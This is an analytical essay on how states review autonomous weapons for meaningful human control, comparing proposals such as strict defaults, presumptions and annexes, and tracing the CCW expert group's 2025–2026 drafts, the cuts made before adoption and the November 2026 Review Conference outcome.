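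A standard works better than a rule when technology changes, because the person applying it can use knowledge that nobody had when it was written. But it works less well when mistakes kill people. If a driver misjudges what is safe, a court can correct the mistake afterwards and warn other drivers. A weapons review at least happens before the weapon is used, but the reviewers must judge the weapon without having seen it used in war. Wrongly rejecting it can also lead to deaths if the army uses a cruder weapon instead.

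### What is known about reviews in practice

No international body checks whether states review their weapons, so the figures count only states that outsiders know do so. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2017) also described the procedures of nine states, though not quite the same nine. The most detailed count, in Jevglevskaja's book *International Law and Weapons Review* (early 2020s), found at least twenty. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. That leaves 18 of the protocol's 174 parties, or about one in ten.

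Even that count includes some states, such as Russia, Italy and Finland, only because they have told other diplomats that they comply. Buchan's 2026 figure of "fewer than 20" comes from a 2019 article. Jevglevskaja remarks that diplomats in Geneva praise weapons reviews so often that a newcomer might think most of their governments conducted them. Some states, however, may review weapons without telling anyone, and others possibly rely on reviews by their allies.

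States have become more open about how they review weapons than about what the reviews find. Denmark published its regulation on reviews in 2018, and Australia published a guide in 2024. Australia has also convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts presented their national practices at the most recent meeting, in Geneva in March 2025. But states have no duty to show their reviews to anyone, as the organisation Article 36 noted in 2016, and they usually classify them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) still describes public evidence of state practice as relatively limited.

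National policies on software changes differ, at least in their wording. American policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute. In a 2016 statement, Britain promised a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. That is less than Australia's continuing reviews but perhaps more than Buchan's test of material change. Under his test, software that defends a state's own network needs a new review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone that has been made lighter and burns less fuel does not. Most updates to a target recogniser fall somewhere between these examples. Armies also increasingly buy AI as a service that the supplier keeps changing, which fits badly with a review tied to a single purchase.

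There seems to be no public record of a review that rejected a weapon because people could not control it. This is weak evidence about how often such rejections happen, because many findings are secret and developers may quietly drop a design when a lawyer objects early.

The nearest known case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within a "kill box" marked out by its operator. An early version had only this autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan did not allow. The Royal Air Force therefore had the missiles modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives this account to show that even armed forces that own such weapons may not accept limited offensive autonomy. The case does show this, but the obstacle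 was the rules for one campaign, and nobody had found that the missile was beyond human control in every setting.

### How lines form by default

When no treaty specifies how much human control is enough, a standard still emerges, and it may be one that nobody would have chosen.

States can reach different answers about the same weapon, and they do not all review the same things. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but, according to Buchan, not means and methods of warfare more generally, so a new tactic for drones it has already approved might not be reviewed. States' definitions of autonomy have also differed. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. As Amoroso and Tamburrini observe, no existing or foreseeable weapon can do that, so the definition postponed the question.

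A state's answer can also change over time. The 2012 US directive set limits on autonomous weapons but let senior officials override them, so a weapon that failed review one year could pass the next. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that sharing good practice would solve this problem.

Disagreement among reviewing states tends to favour approval. If 20 states review a weapon independently and each has a 10% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves is 88%. Real reviewers are not independent, since allies share data and doctrine, but one approval is enough to put a weapon into production. Buyers that do not review the weapon themselves are in effect accepting the most permissive reviewer's standard.

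Weapons already in service can also determine where the line is drawn. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that developing and using weapons shapes what people regard as appropriate, whether or not states agree on it. Air defence crews, for example, have worked for decades with guns that leave them seconds to intervene, and that has come to look like a normal amount of control.

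The same reasoning appears among people who want strict limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to banning all autonomy partly because this would forbid weapons, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. That acceptance is well founded, because these weapons fire at incoming missiles and shells. But it can spread to weapons without the same justification. Israel's Harpy NG can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. The maker of a munition that searches for vehicles could cite those nine hours as accepted practice, even though a truck is much easier to confuse with a civilian object than a radar site is.

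State practice alone does not settle where to draw the line. It becomes customary law only if states also believe the law requires or permits it, and states can reject a weapon they have long used, as most did with anti-personnel mines. With the Brimstone missile, practice moved towards more human control.

A reviewer can also approve a weapon that probably falls short in some area, because each answer taken alone looks like a reason to approve. The organisation Article 36 proposed four areas of questions in 2017. If a reviewer is 80% confident that a weapon does well enough in each area, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that it does well enough in all four is only 41% (0.8⁴). If strengths can offset weaknesses, a reviewer may also count the same strength more than once. For example, a reviewer might use a small search area to justify accepting a broad target profile, a poor radio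 link and software that nobody can explain, even though the area is only small enough to make up for one of them.

Updates can add up in the same way. If ten successive versions each widen a target profile by 7%, the last is almost twice as broad as the original and the safe search area is about half as large, even though no single change looks material. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one they fully reviewed, rather than with the one before it.

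Finally, the reviewer usually works for the buyer. The Lieber Institute recalls that some states that helped to draft Additional Protocol I wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support and the duty went to each state. The lawyers who carry out the reviews often work for the ministry that wants the weapon. The manufacturer may hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can keep reviewers from seeing it. SIPRI points out that testing autonomous functions independently takes a lot of money and expertise. Armies are also under pressure to buy AI faster.

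Reviews can still be a serious check. An army has reason to reject a weapon that might kill its own soldiers, and government lawyers do sometimes give ministers unwelcome advice. But a finding of "lawful under certain conditions" goes to officials who also consider operational and strategic advice, and reviewers may find it easier to add a condition than to refuse.

Officials also fill in the details of a vague policy. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) traced how the Pentagon turned "appropriate levels of human judgment" into testing requirements, training and procedures. One fairly strict requirement is that a weapon must stop or request further instructions if it cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended. A standard can therefore lead to firm rules inside a government. But some rules of engagement are classified, so outsiders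 cannot see all of the rules, and the officials who wrote them can change them.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose reversing the default for weapons that a treaty does not mention. They distinguish five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A person would select every target unless other states agreed to a lower level of control.

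| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Status under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects targets and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | Default |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve before the attack | Agreed exceptions, such as targets that planners have already chosen |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises and can abort | Agreed exceptions, only for defence against objects |
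| 5 | Selects and engages targets within the mission's goals | Nothing more after activation | Never allowed |

Only weapons at levels 4 and 5 are autonomous weapon systems in the sense used here, because at the other levels a person chooses or approves the target. The default would therefore forbid them all, and states could agree to exempt only supervised defensive systems such as the Phalanx. They could not exempt a munition that searches an empty sea for warships, because warships have crews, and the highest level states could agree to for crewed targets is level 3, where a person approves the attack. Anti-vehicle mines seem to be at level 5, so the proposal would go further than the mine ban did.

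Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier wording, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), was slightly looser. It allowed level 4 to be considered for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, which might have covered a sentry gun that fires at people approaching a barracks. The 2021 wording excludes such a gun by limiting the exception to defence against objects.

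Under the strict default, a weapon that nobody foresaw would be unlawful until states jointly agreed to an exception. The state that wanted the exception would bear the burden of proof. It would have to notify the others, describe the weapon's task, surroundings and technology, and give legal and ethical reasons. Under the ICRC's proposed bans, the same weapon would be lawful within general limits unless it was unpredictable or targeted people.

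The proposal could fail because states cannot agree on exceptions. SIPRI (2025) found that more than a decade of talks had brought limited progress and that states were still divided even over definitions. If every exception needed consensus, a state hostile to Israel could block one for Iron Dome, which would give Israel a strong reason to stay out of the treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that willing states might have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over mines. A smaller group would agree more easily, but it might not include the states that build most of the weapons.

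States might also agree to exceptions too readily. A government that wanted one for its own missile defences would have a reason to support its neighbour's, and the list could end up reflecting what the parties already owned. Even if states chose the exceptions well, approval at level 3 can be a formality. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring designs that explain the machine's choices and training that covers its limits, so someone still has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

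### Existing law as a floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for “Meaningful Human Control”* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof made the less ambitious proposal that no interpretation of “meaningful human control” should fall below the protections humanitarian law already provides. She accepted that the phrase is imprecise and saw some advantage in this, because imprecision helps states agree and leaves room for technology to change.

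Because of the floor, an army cannot excuse an unlawful strike by saying that a human controlled it. Suppose an army has an operator approve every strike within two seconds and calls this meaningful human control. If nobody took feasible steps to verify the targets, the strikes would still breach the duty of precaution.

Each state would decide where the floor lies, at least until a court ruled on it. Whoever alleged a breach would usually have to prove it, often without access to the weapon or its records. The floor is therefore subject to the same disagreements as existing law, including when an attack begins and how far apart its strikes may be. It also adds little for a munition that passes every accuracy test but cannot be called back after launch, because the floor permits that munition if existing law does.

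### Making the developer prove it

States could instead name the properties that worry them most, such as targeting that learns in flight or the lack of a time limit, and presume that humans cannot sufficiently control any weapon that has one of them. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to this when they treat loitering, learning and swarming as reasons to require more human control. Buchan already puts a similar burden on technical experts.

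How strong the presumption should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that people cannot sufficiently control the weapon, *L* the harm if reviewers wrongly approve it, and *B* the harm if they wrongly reject it. Rejection causes less expected harm when:

*p × L > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + L)*

If wrongly approving a weapon would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, reviewers should reject it whenever the probability that it rules out sufficient human control is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. People who disagree about the burden of proof may therefore agree on this probability but disagree about how many lives the weapon would save.

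A presumption is more flexible than a ban. It might allow a munition whose learning could only stop it from attacking. It is hard to see what evidence would be enough to allow a munition that can widen its own target profile without limit, so for such a munition the presumption would work like a ban.

The main weakness is that the national reviewer would still decide, using evidence supplied by the developer. Suppose a recogniser errs on average once in 1,000 observations. A test of 1,000 observations has a 37% chance of finding no errors. A developer that runs five such tests has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could submit only that one. Reviewers would need developers to register every test before running it. Even then, rebuttal might become routine if reviewers lacked the skill to challenge a company's data or knew that the army was waiting for the weapon.

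### Annexes and published findings

A treaty could put its general duty in the main text and its figures in a technical annex that the parties revise every few years. The annex might set the longest time a munition may stay active, or the number of clean trials required for a given search. The 1996 mine rules already have a technical annex, and states have updated the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex. They added Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019, but only after someone used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

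The parties would decide at their regular meetings, and whoever wanted a different figure would have to justify it. If they needed consensus, one state could keep an outdated figure in force. If figures instead lapsed unless renewed, one state could remove a limit by refusing to renew it. Revision can also loosen a limit, especially if several armies already exceed it. The CCW holds review conferences about every five years, while an army may want to change its software within hours. An annex would therefore work better for limits that do not depend on the details of the software, such as an expiry time.

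Publishing review findings would address the secrecy. A state could report the kind of weapon, the conditions it attached and its reasons, while withholding the sensor data. National reviewers would still decide, but they would have to justify their decisions to outsiders, and other states could learn from their reasoning. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include transparency duties and verification procedures.

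Governments can fairly object to publishing review results, because an enemy could use a statement that a munition performs badly in snow. They might publish only vague approvals instead, but those could also do harm, since a published approval is a better precedent than a secret one and a manufacturer could quote it to the next buyer. States would need to publish rejections and conditions as well. The Lieber Institute more cautiously asks for openness about how states carry out reviews, if not about the results. That would help outsiders judge whether a procedure is serious, but it would not show where states had drawn the line.

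### What fixed lines get wrong

Fixed lines forbid some uses of weapons unnecessarily. A ban on level 5 would cover a munition that searches an empty sea for twenty minutes as well as one that searches a town for a day. The navy would lose little if it could use a missile with an operator instead. But if the enemy had jammed its radio links, it might lose a battle because of the ban, and a reviewer who could consider the circumstances would have allowed the munition.

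Designers can also work around a rule's wording. If the law limited each flight to an hour, a munition could land after 59 minutes, wait for someone to press a button, and take off again. If it required a person to select the target, an army could describe the target more and more broadly. Amoroso and Tamburrini reasonably count a salvo fired at "that specific line of enemy tanks" as a human choice of targets, but an army might say the same about every tank in a district. The drafters could close these gaps by limiting the total time between human assessments, or by requiring a person to know enough about each target. Each gap they close this way makes the rule more like a standard.

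Fixed lines can also go out of date. Firlej and Taeihagh compare weapons with driverless cars. In 2018 the US transport department stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver, but some states had already written a safety driver into their laws. Such a law protects people while machines drive worse than humans, but leads to more deaths once they drive better. A rule that a person must approve every strike might become outdated in the same way. This would be harder to detect with weapons than with cars, because regulators can count road accidents and other drivers don't try to fool the car.

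Standards go out of date as well, but less visibly. Drivers complain when a speed limit has become too low. But if reviewers come to accept longer searches and broader target profiles, the wording of the standard stays the same, and outsiders may not notice the change until after a war.

Fixed limits suit some properties better than others. The right limit on search area depends on traffic, terrain and the quality of the recogniser, so any single figure would be wrong for most searches. A limit on how long a munition may stay active is easier to set. Inspectors can test a timer, the same figure can apply to every version of the software, and few armies need a loitering munition to stay active after the battle ends. Mines are the difficult exception. Armies value them because they stay active, so even a generous time limit would meet strong resistance.

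## Where states have set fixed limits and where they rely on context

Most governments in the Geneva talks want to set fixed limits on some autonomous weapons and judge the rest by context, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would prohibit first-tier weapons and allow second-tier weapons on conditions, such as limits on area and time, realistic testing, and a way to switch the weapon off. On 3 September 2026, the Swiss delegate named this structure as one of three tests for the expert group's latest draft. The American delegate adopted much the same tests, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

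Governments agree much less about what belongs in the first tier. It could contain only weapons that the law already forbids, which would mainly clarify the law. Or it could include new bans, such as one on weapons that target people. A government that supports "prohibitions and regulations" may have either version in mind.

### The clauses of the December 2025 draft

The draft of 18 December 2025 shows the two tiers as they stood before the final negotiations. The expert group (GGE on LAWS) had accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until everything was agreed.

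| Kind of clause | What it covered | Could a better plan make the use acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned "in all circumstances" | Using weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use | No |
| Banned in "the circumstances of their use" | Using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | Yes |
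| States "shall refrain" | Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons incapable of lawful use, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | No |
| States "should" | Measures of human control, legal reviews, testing, training and steps against bias | Often |

The draft also repeated the ban on attacking civilians, which concerns the choice of target and applies to every weapon.

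The ban "in all circumstances" comes closest to the claim that no operational structure could supply enough control. Besides the rule on unnecessary suffering, it restates the test for inherently indiscriminate weapons and adds a catch-all for any other weapon that could never comply with humanitarian law. On a strict reading, this clause would not ban a weapon that had even one lawful use, such as operating for ten seconds over an empty sea. A reference to normal or expected use would have made it harder to rely on such contrived examples, but the clause did not include one.

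The ban tied to circumstances would rule out the hour-long search of 50 square kilometres in the earlier example, but could allow the same munition in a smaller area.

The limits that deal most directly with the technology were in the last row. States "should" ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. They should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself. Weapons that can widen their own target profile and weapons that never expire are the best candidates for a fixed limit, yet the draft used "should", its weakest verb, for both. The "and/or" would also allow a munition with a self-destruct timer that people cannot deactivate.

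One could defend the weak verb "should" by pointing out that states had not decided whether the instrument would be binding. Negotiators can later change it to "must" in a sentence about machine learning, but the stronger verb will do little unless the sentence is clear enough to apply.

### Whether a lack of control is a reason for a ban

Human Rights Watch objects that the draft does not prohibit weapons solely because they lack human control. Under the draft, people need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law, so control is a means to compliance. A munition that nobody can recall or explain might not violate any of the draft's prohibitions if it strikes only lawful targets in thousands of realistic trials.

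A defender of the draft could reply that two of its clauses together already imply the missing ban. If people need sufficient control to comply with the law, and some technology rules out that control in every setting, nobody could ever use that technology lawfully. The ban "in all circumstances" would therefore cover it without a separate clause.

This argument works only if control is a strict legal condition of every lawful use. The clause could instead mean that control is the usual way to ensure that a weapon complies. A crew that releases an erratic weapon over an empty sea may break no rule, even though it has little control over the weapon. The word "context-appropriate" is another difficulty, because a state could say that very little control is appropriate where there is nobody to hurt.

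Human Rights Watch therefore seems right about the draft. A treaty could meet the objection by banning weapons that people "cannot meaningfully control", which is roughly what the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). States would still have to agree on how much control is meaningful.

### What the group cut before adopting the text

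Three more drafts followed, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, according to UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office. On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair stopped the clock so that delegations could finish, and the group adopted its report by consensus that night.

The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, delegations described what the adopted elements lacked. The table compares their statements, taken from the United Nations transcript, with the December draft and with the July draft as the ICRC and the group's chair described it.

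| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Included | Included | Left out, according to Brazil |
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use | Included | Included | Left out |
| Human authorisation for significant changes to a system's mission | Included as a "should" | Included | Left out, according to Norway |
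| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Included | Left out |
| Legal review after significant modifications | Included as a "should" | Included | Left out |

The restriction to military objects was already gone by July. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version also lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had raised fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

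The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained one of the cuts. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in the clause on manufacturing and stockpiling because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He therefore removed the whole paragraph on 3 September and left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium expressed regret that morning, and the Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile did so in the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

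This may be the most important loss for categorical limits, because it was the only ban in the December draft that would have kept some weapons out of arsenals altogether. The others concerned the use of weapons. States still have to review new weapons under existing law, but the elements themselves give a state no reason to avoid building and storing a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

Delegations disagreed over whether reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability belong in humanitarian law at all. In den Bosch said that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms, and he added explanations to the draft to try to address their concerns. Chile complained that explainability was by then weaker than the other three, and within a day and a half all four terms were gone from the draft. Brazil later said that every earlier version of the rolling text had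 referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft used none of these words. On this point, the group lost its gains from the summer and ended roughly where it had been in December.

The limit on self-modifying systems would have covered munitions that learn to widen their own target profile in flight. The group may have dropped it only in the last hours. On the Friday evening, Turkey was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph about mission parameters. A week later, Norway said the requirement for human authorisation had not been mature enough to include.

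States do not always delete text because they reject it. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the subjects that need more work, and the American delegate said that the group had run out of time. But repeatedly deleting text is also an easy way to reach consensus. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs.

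Some provisions survived, and at least one seems to have become stronger. The elements affirm that states cannot transfer accountability to machines and recognise that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. They also include measures against bias. The December draft used "should" in the paragraph on legal reviews, but according to Turkey, the text on the last evening used "must".

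The new word order, "control and human judgment", was also a compromise. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier "human judgment and control" but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy's delegate later said that people may exercise the human element "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could cover a commander who sets limits before launch, or a programmer who wrote the targeting software years earlier and has never seen the battlefield. If the programmer's role is enough, almost any weapon would meet the requirement.

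### A wide definition and a narrow commitment

Before the group adopted the elements, in den Bosch put on record how the group had understood the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. Some states had proposed counting a system as autonomous only if its designers built it for that purpose or if autonomy was its primary function, but the group did not adopt those proposals.

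This makes the definition hard to evade but very broad, since it covers naval guns as well as munitions that seek out human targets. Few governments would ban everything within it. Any fixed limit therefore has to apply to a smaller group of weapons, defined by a further feature such as their targets or their ability to learn.

States also argued about how much a person must decide for a weapon to fall outside the definition. One version excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". In a United Nations transcript, one delegation objects that whoever chose the target has already made the judgement that matters. That seems right for a homing missile fired at a particular ship, which nobody would call autonomous just because the operator did not set the exact moment of impact. It is less clearly right for a munition that waits for hours near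 a chosen building, because families may arrive in the meantime.

In its own statement the same evening, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law. It understood "must" in the text to express only obligations each state already has, which for Turkey do not include those of Additional Protocol I. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

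Other states do not have to share Turkey's reading, but Turkey made its consent depend on it, and the group had already agreed that the elements would not prejudge the nature of any instrument. The argument that the draft implicitly banned weapons beyond human control also fails under this reading. If control adds nothing to existing law, a reviewer can reject a weapon that lacks it only if the weapon would break some other rule.

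### The United States and Russia

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets American policy. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks, but only if they fire at objects. An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore needs senior approval, whereas the ICRC would ban it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

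The directive therefore sets no fixed limit on any type of autonomous weapon. Its strengths are that senior officials must review a new weapon twice, with test results, and that it can accommodate a design nobody foresaw. Its weakness is that the same department buys the weapons, judges them and can rewrite the directive.

In 2025, American diplomats opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, they said that humanitarian law does not require it, that states read such terms differently, and that combining judgement and control in one standard leaves more room for different interpretations. The last point has merit as a reason to write separate requirements for judgement and control, because a commander can judge carefully before launch and have no control afterwards. In September 2026, the American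 delegate praised the adopted paragraphs for explaining how control and judgement relate. He asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

Russia made a similar complaint in 2025, calling the phrase subjective and open to different interpretations. A year later, its delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that these weapons could considerably reduce harm. He called human control important but wanted states to choose its forms. Russia's complaint about subjectivity applies even more to this proposal, because governments that each define control for themselves will differ at least as much as those interpreting a shared phrase. The claim about reduced harm is more serious, and sensor-fused shells give it some support, but they are only one kind of weapon and do not count against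 banning others.

### China's list

China has come closer than the other large military powers to describing a weapon that it would ban everywhere. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- they carry a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
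- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- they learn by interacting with their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

Probably no weapon in service has all five. A buried anti-personnel mine comes closest, because it is lethal, acts without its user, cannot be called off and attacks whoever steps on it, but it does not learn. The Phalanx's crew can switch it off, and the operator of the self-updating munition in the earlier example can cancel the attack while the radio link works.

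If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban would not require armies to give up any weapon they now own, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. It would also add little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. If a single characteristic were enough, the ban would cover every weapon with a lethal payload. A useful ban would fall between these two, such as a ban on any lethal autonomous weapon that either cannot be stopped or expands its own targeting. The 2022 paper does not specify which combination China means.

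The paper calls a system acceptable if it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with humanitarian law. Many real weapons meet neither this standard nor the description of an unacceptable weapon. A loitering munition that does not learn but cannot be recalled would be one example.

China has been cautious about what a treaty should restrict. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted it among 40 countries that had called for new international law, but noted that China supported rules "on use only". A ban on use alone would let states develop and stockpile the weapons. In September 2026, China welcomed the adopted report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say whether the instrument should be binding.

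### The states that want a treaty

Austria wants a binding protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Its delegate warned that, without one, states would interpret the law in many different ways. This worry is reasonable because most states do not publish weapons reviews and many probably do not conduct them. Norway said that the task of finding the limits of acceptable autonomy still lay ahead, and the elements do leave it undone.

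Support for negotiations grew somewhat before the Review Conference. Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and for 47 a year later. Algeria made a similar call on behalf of the African parties. Ireland's delegate said a majority of the treaty's 128 parties now wanted to negotiate.

States that want a treaty differ on what kind they want. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments, and Norway wants guidelines as well as prohibitions. France preferred a negotiating mandate but said it would work with others on a mandate everybody could accept. India asked for more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore said many see a binding treaty as the gold standard but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons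 stayed out.

The ICRC criticised the adopted elements for recalling general principles without giving developers and users specific guidance. It regretted that the elements contained neither of its proposed bans, but still considered them a sufficient basis for negotiations. If negotiations start from a weak text, states that resisted the bans in September can resist them again, but if they wait for a stronger one, armies may by then depend on the weapons the bans would cover.

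### The vote in New York and the Review Conference

In October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC said 163 states supported the call, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is more states than are party to the CCW. But the Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote and they do not bind states, so wide support for a treaty there does not remove any state's power to block one in Geneva. The previous year's resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirmed that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply, while Human Rights Watch says the elements of September 2026 cover only humanitarian law.

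The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

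The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the article reported that most countries favoured a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

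The document's unsettled legal status matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "develop", because delegations will bargain over wording either way. A government may accept a strict limit on self-modifying weapons as a recommendation but refuse it as law. Others may see little point in fighting for strict language that binds nobody. Both have a reason to hold back until they know whether the document will be legally binding.

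The result is still progress compared with the previous Review Conference in 2021. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations then, according to Human Rights Watch. The parties agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022 about "possible measures". They told the group to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023 and to develop the instrument itself in 2026, but none of these steps has yet prohibited a weapon.

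States that lose patience have other options. Panama suggested exploring article 8 of the CCW, the procedure for proposing new protocols, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) described a similar option if consensus failed. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A smaller group could then adopt fixed limits that the 2026 elements lack, but Singapore's warning about absent military powers applies most strongly to this option. The mine ban is some evidence against that warning, because mines have since harmed far fewer people even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.
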